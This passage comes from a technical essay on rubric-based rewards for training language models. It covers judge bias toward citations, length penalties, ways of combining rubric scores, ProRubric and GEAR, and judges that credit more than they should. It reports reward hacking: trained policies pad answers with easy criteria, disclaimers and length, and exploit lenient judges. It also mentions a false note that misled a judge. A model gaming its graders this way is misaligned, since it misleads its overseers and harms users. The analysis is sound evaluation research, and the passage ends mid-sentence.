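The same study suggests that citations still carry some information. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by the adjacent citation scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while claims without any support scored 2.84.

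Other studies that check claims against the cited pages have produced very different results. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% for three AI search engines and 40.3% for Gemini's deep research mode, which writes long reports from many searches. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites another benchmark on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. These numbers don't establish a trend, because the studies differ in their systems, questions and scoring, but they show that a citation's value as a sign depends heavily on which model wrote it.

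### Judges that favor the look of a source

A citation may also earn more than its own three points if it leads the judge to score the rest of the answer higher. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) looks for a preference for answers with citations. In its larger dataset, researchers who could open the sources gave their preferences on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Four language models judged the same pairs without access to the sources.

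After controlling for length and content, an increase of one standard deviation in the variety of cited sources was associated with a 5.2 to 7.5 percentage point higher chance of winning when the language models judged, but only 1.8 points higher when the researchers did. The researchers preferred answers with fewer citations. One model also strongly favored fewer citations, while the others showed a weak effect or none. These are correlations, and every answer compared had at least one citation, so they can't show whether a judge prefers an answer with a citation to the same answer without one.

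Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on a smaller set of 169 pairs, changing one answer's reference list but not its text. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to prefer that answer. The judges were sensitive to how a reference looked but could not open its link. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong paper, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer the answer.

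Other evidence suggests that judges are biased toward apparent authority. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which fake references swayed both human and language-model judges. According to earlier work cited in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), appeals to authority inflate scores even when the prompt tells the judge to resist them. Showing the judge the source may not prevent such errors either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding that judges accept claims the cited passage doesn't justify.

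*Grounded but Not Immune* adds a case in which the judge could investigate for itself. Two judges examined a database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note, presented as an expert's preliminary check, that the work had failed. That judge scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

Most of this research concerns overall scores or comparisons between answers. A rubric judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so a general impression may have less influence. But even a small effect would matter. If naming the NHS led the judge to credit a missing warning one time in ten, the citation would be worth 3.5 points on average in an answer without the warning, and the extra half point would appear under safety.

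## Extremal Goodhart: when more of a required thing makes the answer worse

The warning about the cold remedy improves an answer, no matter who or what put it there, as long as the rest of the answer stays the same, which rarely happens in training. A policy that earns points for dozens of required items learns to include all of them, and a warning is less useful if the person has to find it among 29 other items. The answer can then get worse even though every item is constitutive and the judge reads each one correctly.

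This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which the link between score and quality fails outside the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases.

In model insufficiency, the measure relies on a simplified relationship that is roughly right in the observed range. Their example from machine learning is a curve that someone fits with too few terms because the missing ones are small in the data. Suppose the quality of an answer with *x* required items is

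$$G = x - 0.02x^2$$

Counting items works well if every answer seen so far has five items or fewer, because the squared term then subtracts at most a tenth of the total. But quality peaks at 25 items and falls to zero at 50, while the count keeps rising.

In a change of regime, people have the right relationship for the observed range, but a different one applies beyond some point *a*:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

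Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The instrument can also behave differently, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm stronger than it was designed for.

People may read all of a short answer but only the beginning of a long one. In a trained model's reply to an emergency, shown in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, so someone who stops reading at 2,000 never sees it. The same model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

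### Thirty cautions

A longer rubric for the paracetamol question might list 30 cautions, all correct and relevant. The vital one, about the cold remedy, is worth ten points. The other 29, on matters such as liver disease and heavy drinking, are worth one point each. In this example, the weights are exactly right and the judge makes no mistakes.

Now suppose that each extra caution multiplies the person's chance of noticing any particular one by 0.95. With *k* extra cautions, the value of the answer to the person is

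$$V(k) = (10 + k) \times 0.95^k$$

| Cautions in the answer | Points | Chance of noticing the vital one | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 6 | 15 | 77% | 11.6 |
| 11 | 20 | 60% | 12.0 |
| 21 | 30 | 36% | 10.8 |
| 30 | 39 | 23% | 8.8 |

Each of the first nine extra cautions improves the answer. A rubric writer who had seen only answers with up to six cautions would correctly conclude that more were better, but the answer with full marks is worse than the vital warning alone. In that answer, the person notices the vital warning only 23% of the time. The answer still meets the criterion, which requires only that it contain the warning.

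The 0.95 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.99, the person would notice the vital warning 75% of the time, and the thirtieth caution would still improve the answer. The warning's position also matters, since extra cautions probably distract less from a warning in the first sentence than from one in the middle of a list.

In the intervention test, deleting a minor caution from the answer with 30 cautions raises the answer's value from 8.8 to 9.0, while deleting the vital warning lowers it to 6.9. The first result is odd, because the minor cautions are constitutive by the definition, since each would improve a short answer. In the long answer, each does more harm than good. This is another reason to try the test on several answers, including some much longer than usual.

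### A partial list is only an indicator

Whether the person can understand the answer was one of the things on which its quality depended from the start. The rubric with 30 cautions omits it. Write *L* for the constitutive features that a rubric lists and *U* for those it leaves out:

$$G = f(L, U)$$

The score measures only *L*. A high score is good evidence of quality as long as *U* stays as it was in the answers people had seen. So a partial list of constituents is only an indicator of the whole, even if every item on it is constitutive.

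Ordinary answers are usually short enough to read and stay on the subject, so rubric writers understandably don't think to require either quality. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated from reference answers. A good reference answer shows what to include, but not the faults that a very different answer might have.

Trained models can write much longer answers than experts do. Doctors and nurses who answered the questions in *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, wrote 94 words on average. Typical model answers are 200 to 500 words long. By the end of a training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers averaged 5,778 characters, or roughly 900 words.

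Full marks on a partial list are still worth more than full marks for a citation. If the judge is right, the answer credited with 30 cautions contains all 30, and an editor could make it excellent by cutting.

### A model that wins with the rubric and loses without it

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a policy optimizes a partial list under a fairly reliable judge. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts. The training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of verdicts.

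The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It compared the model's answers from before and after training on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. In the rubric-free comparison, the judges saw each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models judged in both cases, so the reversal comes from the criteria they applied. Leaving out ties, the two methods picked the same winner on only 28% of prompts. On 304 prompts, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it, while the opposite happened on eight.

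The rubric-free ratings changed as follows. The right-hand column is for the same training run on HealthBench questions, which were not part of the training:

| Dimension | Change, medical prompts | Change, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

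Only completeness clearly improved. It is also the dimension closest to what the rubrics rewarded, since presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. Conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 as the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues note that the milder changes on HealthBench are consistent with its more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria make up 76.1% of the weight. This can't explain the ratings in the table, because the rubric-free judges weren't given those rubrics and the policy wasn't trained on them. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less on these questions, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

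Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through eight stages of training to see how the rise in false claims related to the rubric. They compared answers only with other answers to the same prompt, because models satisfy fewer criteria and make more errors on hard prompts, which would have made pooled results misleading. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false had practically no correlation with the criteria (−0.01).

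So the extra errors seem to come with the extra material. They can still be serious for a reader, because acting on one false claim, such as a wrong dose, can do harm even if every other claim is right. If each claim has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 74% chance of containing no errors, but one with 30 claims has only a 40% chance.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They suggest changing the weights or adding criteria against specific faults to test whether the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each configuration only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar reversal mainly to how the scores are added up.

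The rubric-free judges weren't neutral either. Their instructions listed conciseness as a dimension and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most patients would probably agree with that ranking, but the 78.4% still partly reflects a standard Mahmoud and colleagues chose. No human readers compared the answers.

The result also held for science questions. In a similar run, the trained model won 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons, its best result in four runs. Two of the runs used a weaker training judge, whose errors worsened the decline in overall quality.

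### Penalties for length

Since 2026, some medical evaluations have lowered the scores of long answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the reason: longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria, and developers can use length to raise scores without making a model any more useful. For an answer of *L* characters with a score of *S* out of 100, the adjusted score is

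$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - \lambda\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

The penalty *λ* for every 500 characters is 2.99 points on HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, its 1,000 hardest questions. It is 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 conversations written by physicians. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. Answers under 2,000 characters get a bonus at the same rate.

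The adjustment changed the ranking of OpenAI's own models. Of the five in its comparison, GPT-5.1 had the highest HealthBench score before the adjustment and the lowest after it:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

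Outside evaluators have adopted the method too. *InclusionMed* (2026), which tests models on several medical benchmarks, applies the adjustment to each of the 4,200 grades a model receives on HealthBench Professional before averaging them.

A model trained directly on a rubric can lose far more to the length adjustment than GPT-5.1 did. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case for a medical model. After 200 training steps in which a judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, the model's answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria in the training rubrics. The model scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard before the length adjustment and 3.8 after. When the judge instead gave one overall score, the answers were about half as long and met 72.9% of the criteria, but the adjusted score was 31.9.

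A score of 3.8 is low enough to cast doubt on the penalty too. A blank answer earns no points, but it is 2,000 characters under the threshold, so the formula would give it a bonus of 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard. It would then outscore a model that had met nearly nine in ten of its training criteria. The formula's straight line is a simplified relationship derived from a limited range of answers, so it is open to model insufficiency for both very short and very long answers.

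The length penalty also does little to deter short indicators. On the 20-point paracetamol rubric, a 50-character stock disclaimer earns three points, or 15 on a scale of 100, and loses only 0.3 at HealthBench's rate. A 500-character explanation of how to add up the doses from two medicines loses 3.0. If no criterion asks for the explanation, training a policy on the adjusted score favors dropping it and keeping the disclaimer.

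Developers are already shortening answers because of the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating models for HealthBench Professional. Its developers added a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters to the instructions, with a maximum of 4,000, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. In their data, shorter answers didn't always score higher. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out material the rubric required. Those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71.

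Limiting length during training may not help much either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised their score on physician-written criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1. The untrained model scored 54.1. A shorter answer can still be filled with the wrong things, so length is at best a rough measure of what went wrong.

### Disclaimers and formatting in large amounts

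Unlike a vital warning, an indicator can become evidence of lower quality when an answer contains a lot of it. One stock disclaimer may be a sign of a careful answer, but an answer with a dozen is probably worse than average, because a model that pads its answers with disclaimers is likely to pad them with other things.

The training run by Mahmoud and colleagues fits this pattern. The share of disclaimer criteria that the answers met more than doubled, but the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly lower on safety. The disclaimers may still have helped a little, with new errors doing more harm. Even so, the result shows that answers can meet many more safety criteria without seeming any safer to another judge.

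Developers have also run into boilerplate in their training data. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports on a medical model trained to supply rubric points that its answers had missed. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.503 to 0.601, but fell by 0.252 on a subset of questions where the model had got worse. The developers undid that round of training, then removed boilerplate that came from medical chart templates, used cleaner examples and trained for less time. The score reached 0.634, but because they made all three changes at once, the effect of removing the boilerplate is unknown.

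Formatting is contributory in moderation, but too much defeats its purpose. Bold type helps a worried person find the warning about the cold remedy if the rest of the answer is in ordinary type. If every sentence is bold, the warning is no easier to find than if none were. Both answers would earn the same points under a criterion that requires bold type.

*WHBench* limits the damage by giving formatting very little weight. An answer loses one point for bad formatting, whereas it gains six points for meeting one of the safety criteria and loses five for failing it. The low weight reduces the incentive to add formatting but doesn't discourage excess.

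Cutting is easier when the excess consists of indicators. If 15 of the 29 extra cautions in the long paracetamol answer are stock disclaimers, deleting them raises the reader's chance of noticing the vital warning from 23% to 49% without removing any advice. Deleting 15 real cautions would raise the chance just as much, but one of them might have been the note on liver disease that this reader needed.

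## How adding up scores lets indicators pay for a missed requirement

Suppose an answer to the paracetamol question gives the correct maximum, names the NHS, ends with a stock disclaimer, suggests asking a pharmacist and uses clear headings, but never mentions the cold remedy. It earns 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75. An answer that gives only the maximum and the warning about the cold remedy earns 10 points, or 0.50. Best-of-n selection would show the person the long answer, even though the short one keeps them safe.

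The judge has made no mistake, and no item in the rubric carries more points than the warning. The problem comes from adding up the points, because the citation, the disclaimer, the mention of a pharmacist and the headings are worth ten points together, which more than offset the five that the answer loses by omitting the warning.

### Three ways to combine the same items

A developer can keep the six items and combine them differently, for example with a conjunction or a gate. A conjunction groups the maximum and the warning into a single ten-point item that an answer earns only by meeting both. A gate is stricter and sets the whole score to zero if the warning is missing.

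| Answer | Weighted sum | Maximum and warning grouped | Warning as a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything except the warning | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only the maximum and the warning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the four small items | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Grouping only ties the unsafe answer with the short safe one, because the four small items still add up to ten points. The gate puts the safe answer ahead.

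Raising the weight of the warning would also work, but it would need more than ten points, the total for the four small items. The required weight grows with the length of the rubric. In the rubric with 30 cautions, the vital one had ten points and would need more than 29 to outweigh the others combined.

The choice also affects what a policy learns. Let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the probability that the policy meets criterion *j*, and *W* the total number of points. Under a weighted sum, the expected score rises with *p*<sub>j</sub> at a fixed rate:

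$$\frac{\partial E[S]}{\partial p_j} = \frac{w_j}{W}$$

The points for meeting a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet or on what else the answer contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that it is therefore rational to target the easy criteria. An answer can get as many points for a reminder to stay hydrated, which takes no clinical reasoning, as for correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care, which does. This argument is about what the score rewards and doesn't prove that training will lead a model to target the easy criteria.

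If criterion *j* belongs to a group *k* worth *w*<sub>k</sub> points, and the criteria are independent, the rate under conjunction is

$$\frac{\partial E[S]}{\partial p_j} = \frac{w_k}{W}\prod_{i \in k,\; i \ne j} p_i$$

A criterion now pays only to the extent that the policy is likely to meet the rest of its group. Suppose the policy states the correct maximum in 80% of its answers, includes the warning in 10%, and includes each small item in half of them. The rates are then:

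| Criterion | Weighted sum | Grouped | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Maximum | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Named source | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

Grouping raises the reward for including the warning but doesn't change the reward for the citation. The gate cuts the reward for the citation to a tenth of what it was. But both methods also reduce the reward for stating the correct maximum, because stating it adds little or nothing to the scores of the 90% of answers that lack the warning.

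### Weights in rubrics written by experts

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* has a measure of how cheaply an answer can miss something essential. Failure score retention is the largest share of the score an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion and meeting all the others. If *C* is the set of core criteria,

$$\mathrm{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

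The paracetamol rubric has a retention of 0.75 if its core is the maximum and the warning. The guide's faulty rubric for a decision memo gives the recommendation one of 16 points, so a memo that recommends nothing can still score 94%.

The researchers applied the measure to 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. Retention averaged 0.95, and core criteria carried an average of 83.5% of the weight. High retention mostly results from having many criteria. A rubric with 20 equally weighted core criteria would also have a retention of 0.95, and 5% might be the right weight for each. High retention does harm when one criterion matters far more than the rest.

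Some rubrics give more weight to less essential criteria, which is a more direct sign of bad weighting. The researchers correlated each rubric's weights with ratings of how essential its criteria were. The average correlation was weakly positive, at 0.195, but it was negative for 10 of the 48 rubrics where it could be calculated. In the other 12, every criterion got the same rating. The ratings came from a language model given five expert personas, so a negative correlation shows that the model's ratings conflicted with the weights a human set, and the human may have been right.

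A criterion's influence in practice may also differ from its stated weight. Some judges return a continuous score for each criterion instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence is then its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 when a citation is present and 0.1 when it is missing, because citations are easy to spot, but only 0.6 and 0.4 for the warning. The three-point citation then has an influence of 2.4, and the five-point warning an influence of 1.

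As a remedy, Fan and colleagues had better results from limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers than from rescaling the scores to make every gap equal. With one judge, rescaling reduced the share of groups of answers that the score ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the noise in it.

### Higher coverage, worse decisions

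*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether adding up scores is itself harmful in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example whether it clearly states an emergency referral.

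Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. When the runs were repeated, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of the medical comparisons they decided.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

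| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The new weights tripled the points for critical criteria, removed points for formatting and duplicate criteria, and added a small penalty for needless tests. Their failure is understandable, because a policy can still make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting three or four easy ones. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, tripling the critical ones raises each from about 3% of the total to about 9%.

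Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10 recovered slightly more. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that one overall mark worked better than a weighted sum.

A penalty for moving away from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Appropriateness then stayed at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4.

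The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate a published set of example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model, and coverage matched ProRubric's. So rubric scores can help select answers to learn from, even when training directly on those scores does harm. Part of the gain may come from whichever model wrote the examples. The fine-tuned model also did worse on tests outside its training, losing 5.7 points on a medical licensing test.

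### What ProRubric recovers

In ProRubric, the researchers' own method, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five "dimensions" before training. These follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each dimension as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause. This clause names something that voids the whole dimension, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per dimension, and each dimension is worth the combined points of its original criteria.

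In one prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs is worth ten points, and stating that the pain came after the accident, which the user has just said, is worth eight. An answer that met every criterion except the warning signs would still score 96%. ProRubric turns the checklist into four dimensions, and an answer that fails the one on recognizing an emergency loses 59 points, or 25%.

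The failure clauses are there because requiring criteria to be met together affects only what the criteria cover. No criterion in these checklists forbade a needless high-risk test, so grouping alone could not reliably discourage one. In the study's edit experiment, adding such a test barely changed the weighted sum but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points. However, removing most of the failure clauses reduced appropriateness after training by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

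Strictness doesn't seem to explain why the successful versions work either. A version that gave partial credit for each dimension reached 36.3, practically the same as the strict version. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

ProRubric's answers were still 17 points less appropriate than the untrained model's. The score still adds up the dimensions, so extra material still raises it, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters compared with the untrained model's 3,000. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 33% of the comparisons it decided and the other in 80%. ProRubric also scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA (61.1 against 62.9). Many ResearchQA questions need an exhaustive survey, so a policy that collects items gives the answers some of the breadth they need.

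The researchers repeated the comparison in other domains, using four general criteria, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and includes only material that helps. These were the changes from the untrained model:

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

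Nobody knows why writing improved. The researchers suggest that a policy trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. But when they placed similar amounts of extra material inside an answer or after it, the reward was about the same. This shows that the reward doesn't favor integration, though the policy may still have learned it. Another possible explanation is that readers of a story or an essay want more development, so adding material helps more often there than in a reply about a baby with a fever.

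### Missing criteria or faulty addition

In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges preferred the trained model only when they used the rubric. The researchers blame what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blames adding up the scores.

The two explanations concern different parts of quality, *G* = *f*(*L*, *U*). Mahmoud and colleagues focus on *U*, the features that a rubric leaves out. The other study focuses on how *f* combines the listed features, since a weighted sum treats them as interchangeable when they aren't. Both explanations can be true of the same rubric.

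The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational, because they never trained with a changed rubric or a different way of combining the criteria. The other study provides stronger evidence because it intervened on the cause it proposed. The result for grouping is the clearest, because the criteria were worded identically and all three runs with grouping ended above all three runs with the weighted sum. The result for the overall mark is less clear, because a judge who gives a general impression can mark an answer down for burying the advice even if no criterion mentions it. This control may therefore add missing criteria as well as stop the scores from being added up.

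The same study also contains the best evidence for Mahmoud and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers kept the weighted sum but added a criterion that the answer should address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Here is what it did to appropriateness:

| | Without the added criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

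Adding the criterion helped the weighted sum about as much as grouping did, and using both helped more than either alone. We would expect this if the rubrics had both faults.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of missing criteria. The new item is almost the same as the physicians' criteria, so the model was partly trained on what it was tested on. The item was also given the weight of an average ProRubric dimension, which made it between a sixth and a third of the new total. And the training judge applied it badly, failing 56% of paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original answer. The researchers conclude that the item worked mainly by discouraging long answers.

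Adding up the scores accounts for about a third of the points lost in medicine and less in science, where grouping the criteria or giving one overall mark recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. The best medical result, 44.1, came from combining an overall mark with the new criterion, and it still left ten points of the loss unexplained. The criteria may still omit something, or the judge may be crediting answers that don't meet them.

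### Credit that depends on another criterion

A weighted sum can also give points for an item that has no value in a particular answer. If an answer gives the maximum as 10,000 mg and attributes it to the NHS, the citation still gets its three points, although it only makes a dangerous figure more convincing. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that would justify them doesn't hold. This includes false penalties, as when an answer that gives no medical advice loses points for lacking a medical disclaimer.

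Their method, GEAR, starts with a language model that draws a graph of which criteria depend on which others. The judge then gives each criterion *i* a probability *p*<sub>i</sub> of being met, and the method discounts that probability if the criteria it depends on are doubtful:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product runs over the criteria *j* that *i* depends on, and *λ* is the share of *i*'s credit that remains when *j* fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if *i* doesn't apply without *j*. Setting every *λ* to 1 gives the weighted sum, and setting them all to 0 gives a gate when the verdicts are yes or no.

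Suppose the citation's score depends strongly on whether the maximum is correct. If the judge is certain the maximum is wrong, the citation earns 0.6 points instead of 3. If the judge thinks the maximum is as likely to be right as wrong, the citation earns 1.8.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and tested them on medical, writing and legal questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

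| Rule | HealthBench (500 questions) | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 72.6 |

Hard gates did worse than adding up the points. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy verdicts, since if the judge wrongly fails a criterion, a gate removes all the credit that depends on it. On 300 human-labeled cases, GEAR preserved 65% of the credit that was due, while hard gates preserved 23%. The graph also has to be correct, since a version with randomly rewired links scored 55.8 on HealthBench, slightly below the weighted sum.

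Developers can get part of the benefit by writing the conditions into the criteria. The citation criterion, for example, could read "names a source for the correct maximum". When Lv and colleagues did this and still added up the points, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

These tests score answers with rubrics, so on their own they can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't cover. People preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of non-tied comparisons, but they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric rather than medical accuracy. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that GEAR also can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

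### The price of strictness

Conjunction, which scores an answer zero unless it meets every criterion, gives a policy less to learn from. Suppose a policy meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently. Only 4% of its answers meet all 30, and in a group of eight answers there is a 71% chance that none does. All eight then get the same reward, zero, so the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. Something similar happened when the ProRubric researchers merged all the dimensions into one. In 63% to 66% of the groups, every answer got the same reward, and coverage was 33.5 instead of 35.0.

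A judge's errors also accumulate across criteria. If a judge wrongly fails each criterion 5% of the time, a faultless answer passes all eight criteria in a group only 66% of the time.

Grouping the maximum and the warning also penalizes near misses too heavily. An answer that states the correct maximum but omits the warning scores the same as one that puts the maximum at 10,000 mg, even though the correct maximum is still useful, particularly to someone who turns out not to be taking anything else that contains paracetamol. A weighted sum gives too much credit for meeting only one of the two requirements, while conjunction gives none. This is why the *Hitchhikers Guide* counts bundling several requirements into one criterion as a fault, unless the rubric offers partial credit.

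Some developers use less strict gates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues train models to answer questions about images. An answer scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, but it may partly meet one. Their models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 tests than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The method also differs in several other ways, so the gain is only weak evidence about the gate's effect. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, violating a strict criterion lowers only the score for the dimension it belongs to.

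A strict rule also makes it more important to know which criteria are constitutive. In the ProRubric example about the car accident, an answer fails the whole emergency dimension if it doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking, even if it sends them straight to a hospital. That advice has a medical purpose, since the user may need surgery. But the dimension on clear communication fails any answer that doesn't end with a summary, however clear the rest is. In a weighted sum, an answer can gain a few points it doesn't deserve by meeting an indicator, but when every criterion in a group is required, a good answer can fail the whole group by missing one. If clear headings were in the same group as the maximum and the warning, a safe three-sentence answer without them would lose all the points for both.

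## When the judge misreads a constitutive criterion

Suppose an answer to the paracetamol question states the correct maximum and then says "check your other medicines". This doesn't meet the rubric's five-point criterion for warning about the cold remedy, because it doesn't tell the person what to look for on the package or to add the doses together. But answers with the full warning often contain a similar sentence, so a lenient judge may award the five points anyway.

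A wrong verdict changes what earns points, although the criterion still requires the same thing. If the judge looks for the phrase instead of the warning itself, an answer earns points for something that usually accompanies the warning, and the constitutive criterion works like an indicator in practice.

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 give the full warning and 10 give only the phrase. If the judge credits all 70, 86% of the credited answers contain the full warning. If training then adds the phrase to the other 30, the judge credits all 100 and the average score rises by 0.075, but still only 60 answers contain the full warning. That number could even fall, because the phrase is shorter than the warning and earns the same points.

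### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from such errors. Their four training runs used either a weak or a strong judge, on medical or science rubrics, and their panel of three frontier models served as the reference. On answers from the untrained model, the two judges compared with the panel's majority as follows:

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly failed |
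|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges gave too much credit more often than too little. Giving too much is probably more harmful in training, because it rewards something the policy can repeat. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training runs that used deliberately degraded checks, while an exact program also scored every answer. Policies exploited the checks that accepted too much, but flaws that still ranked the answers correctly did no harm.

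To follow the errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts every 25 steps. They picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

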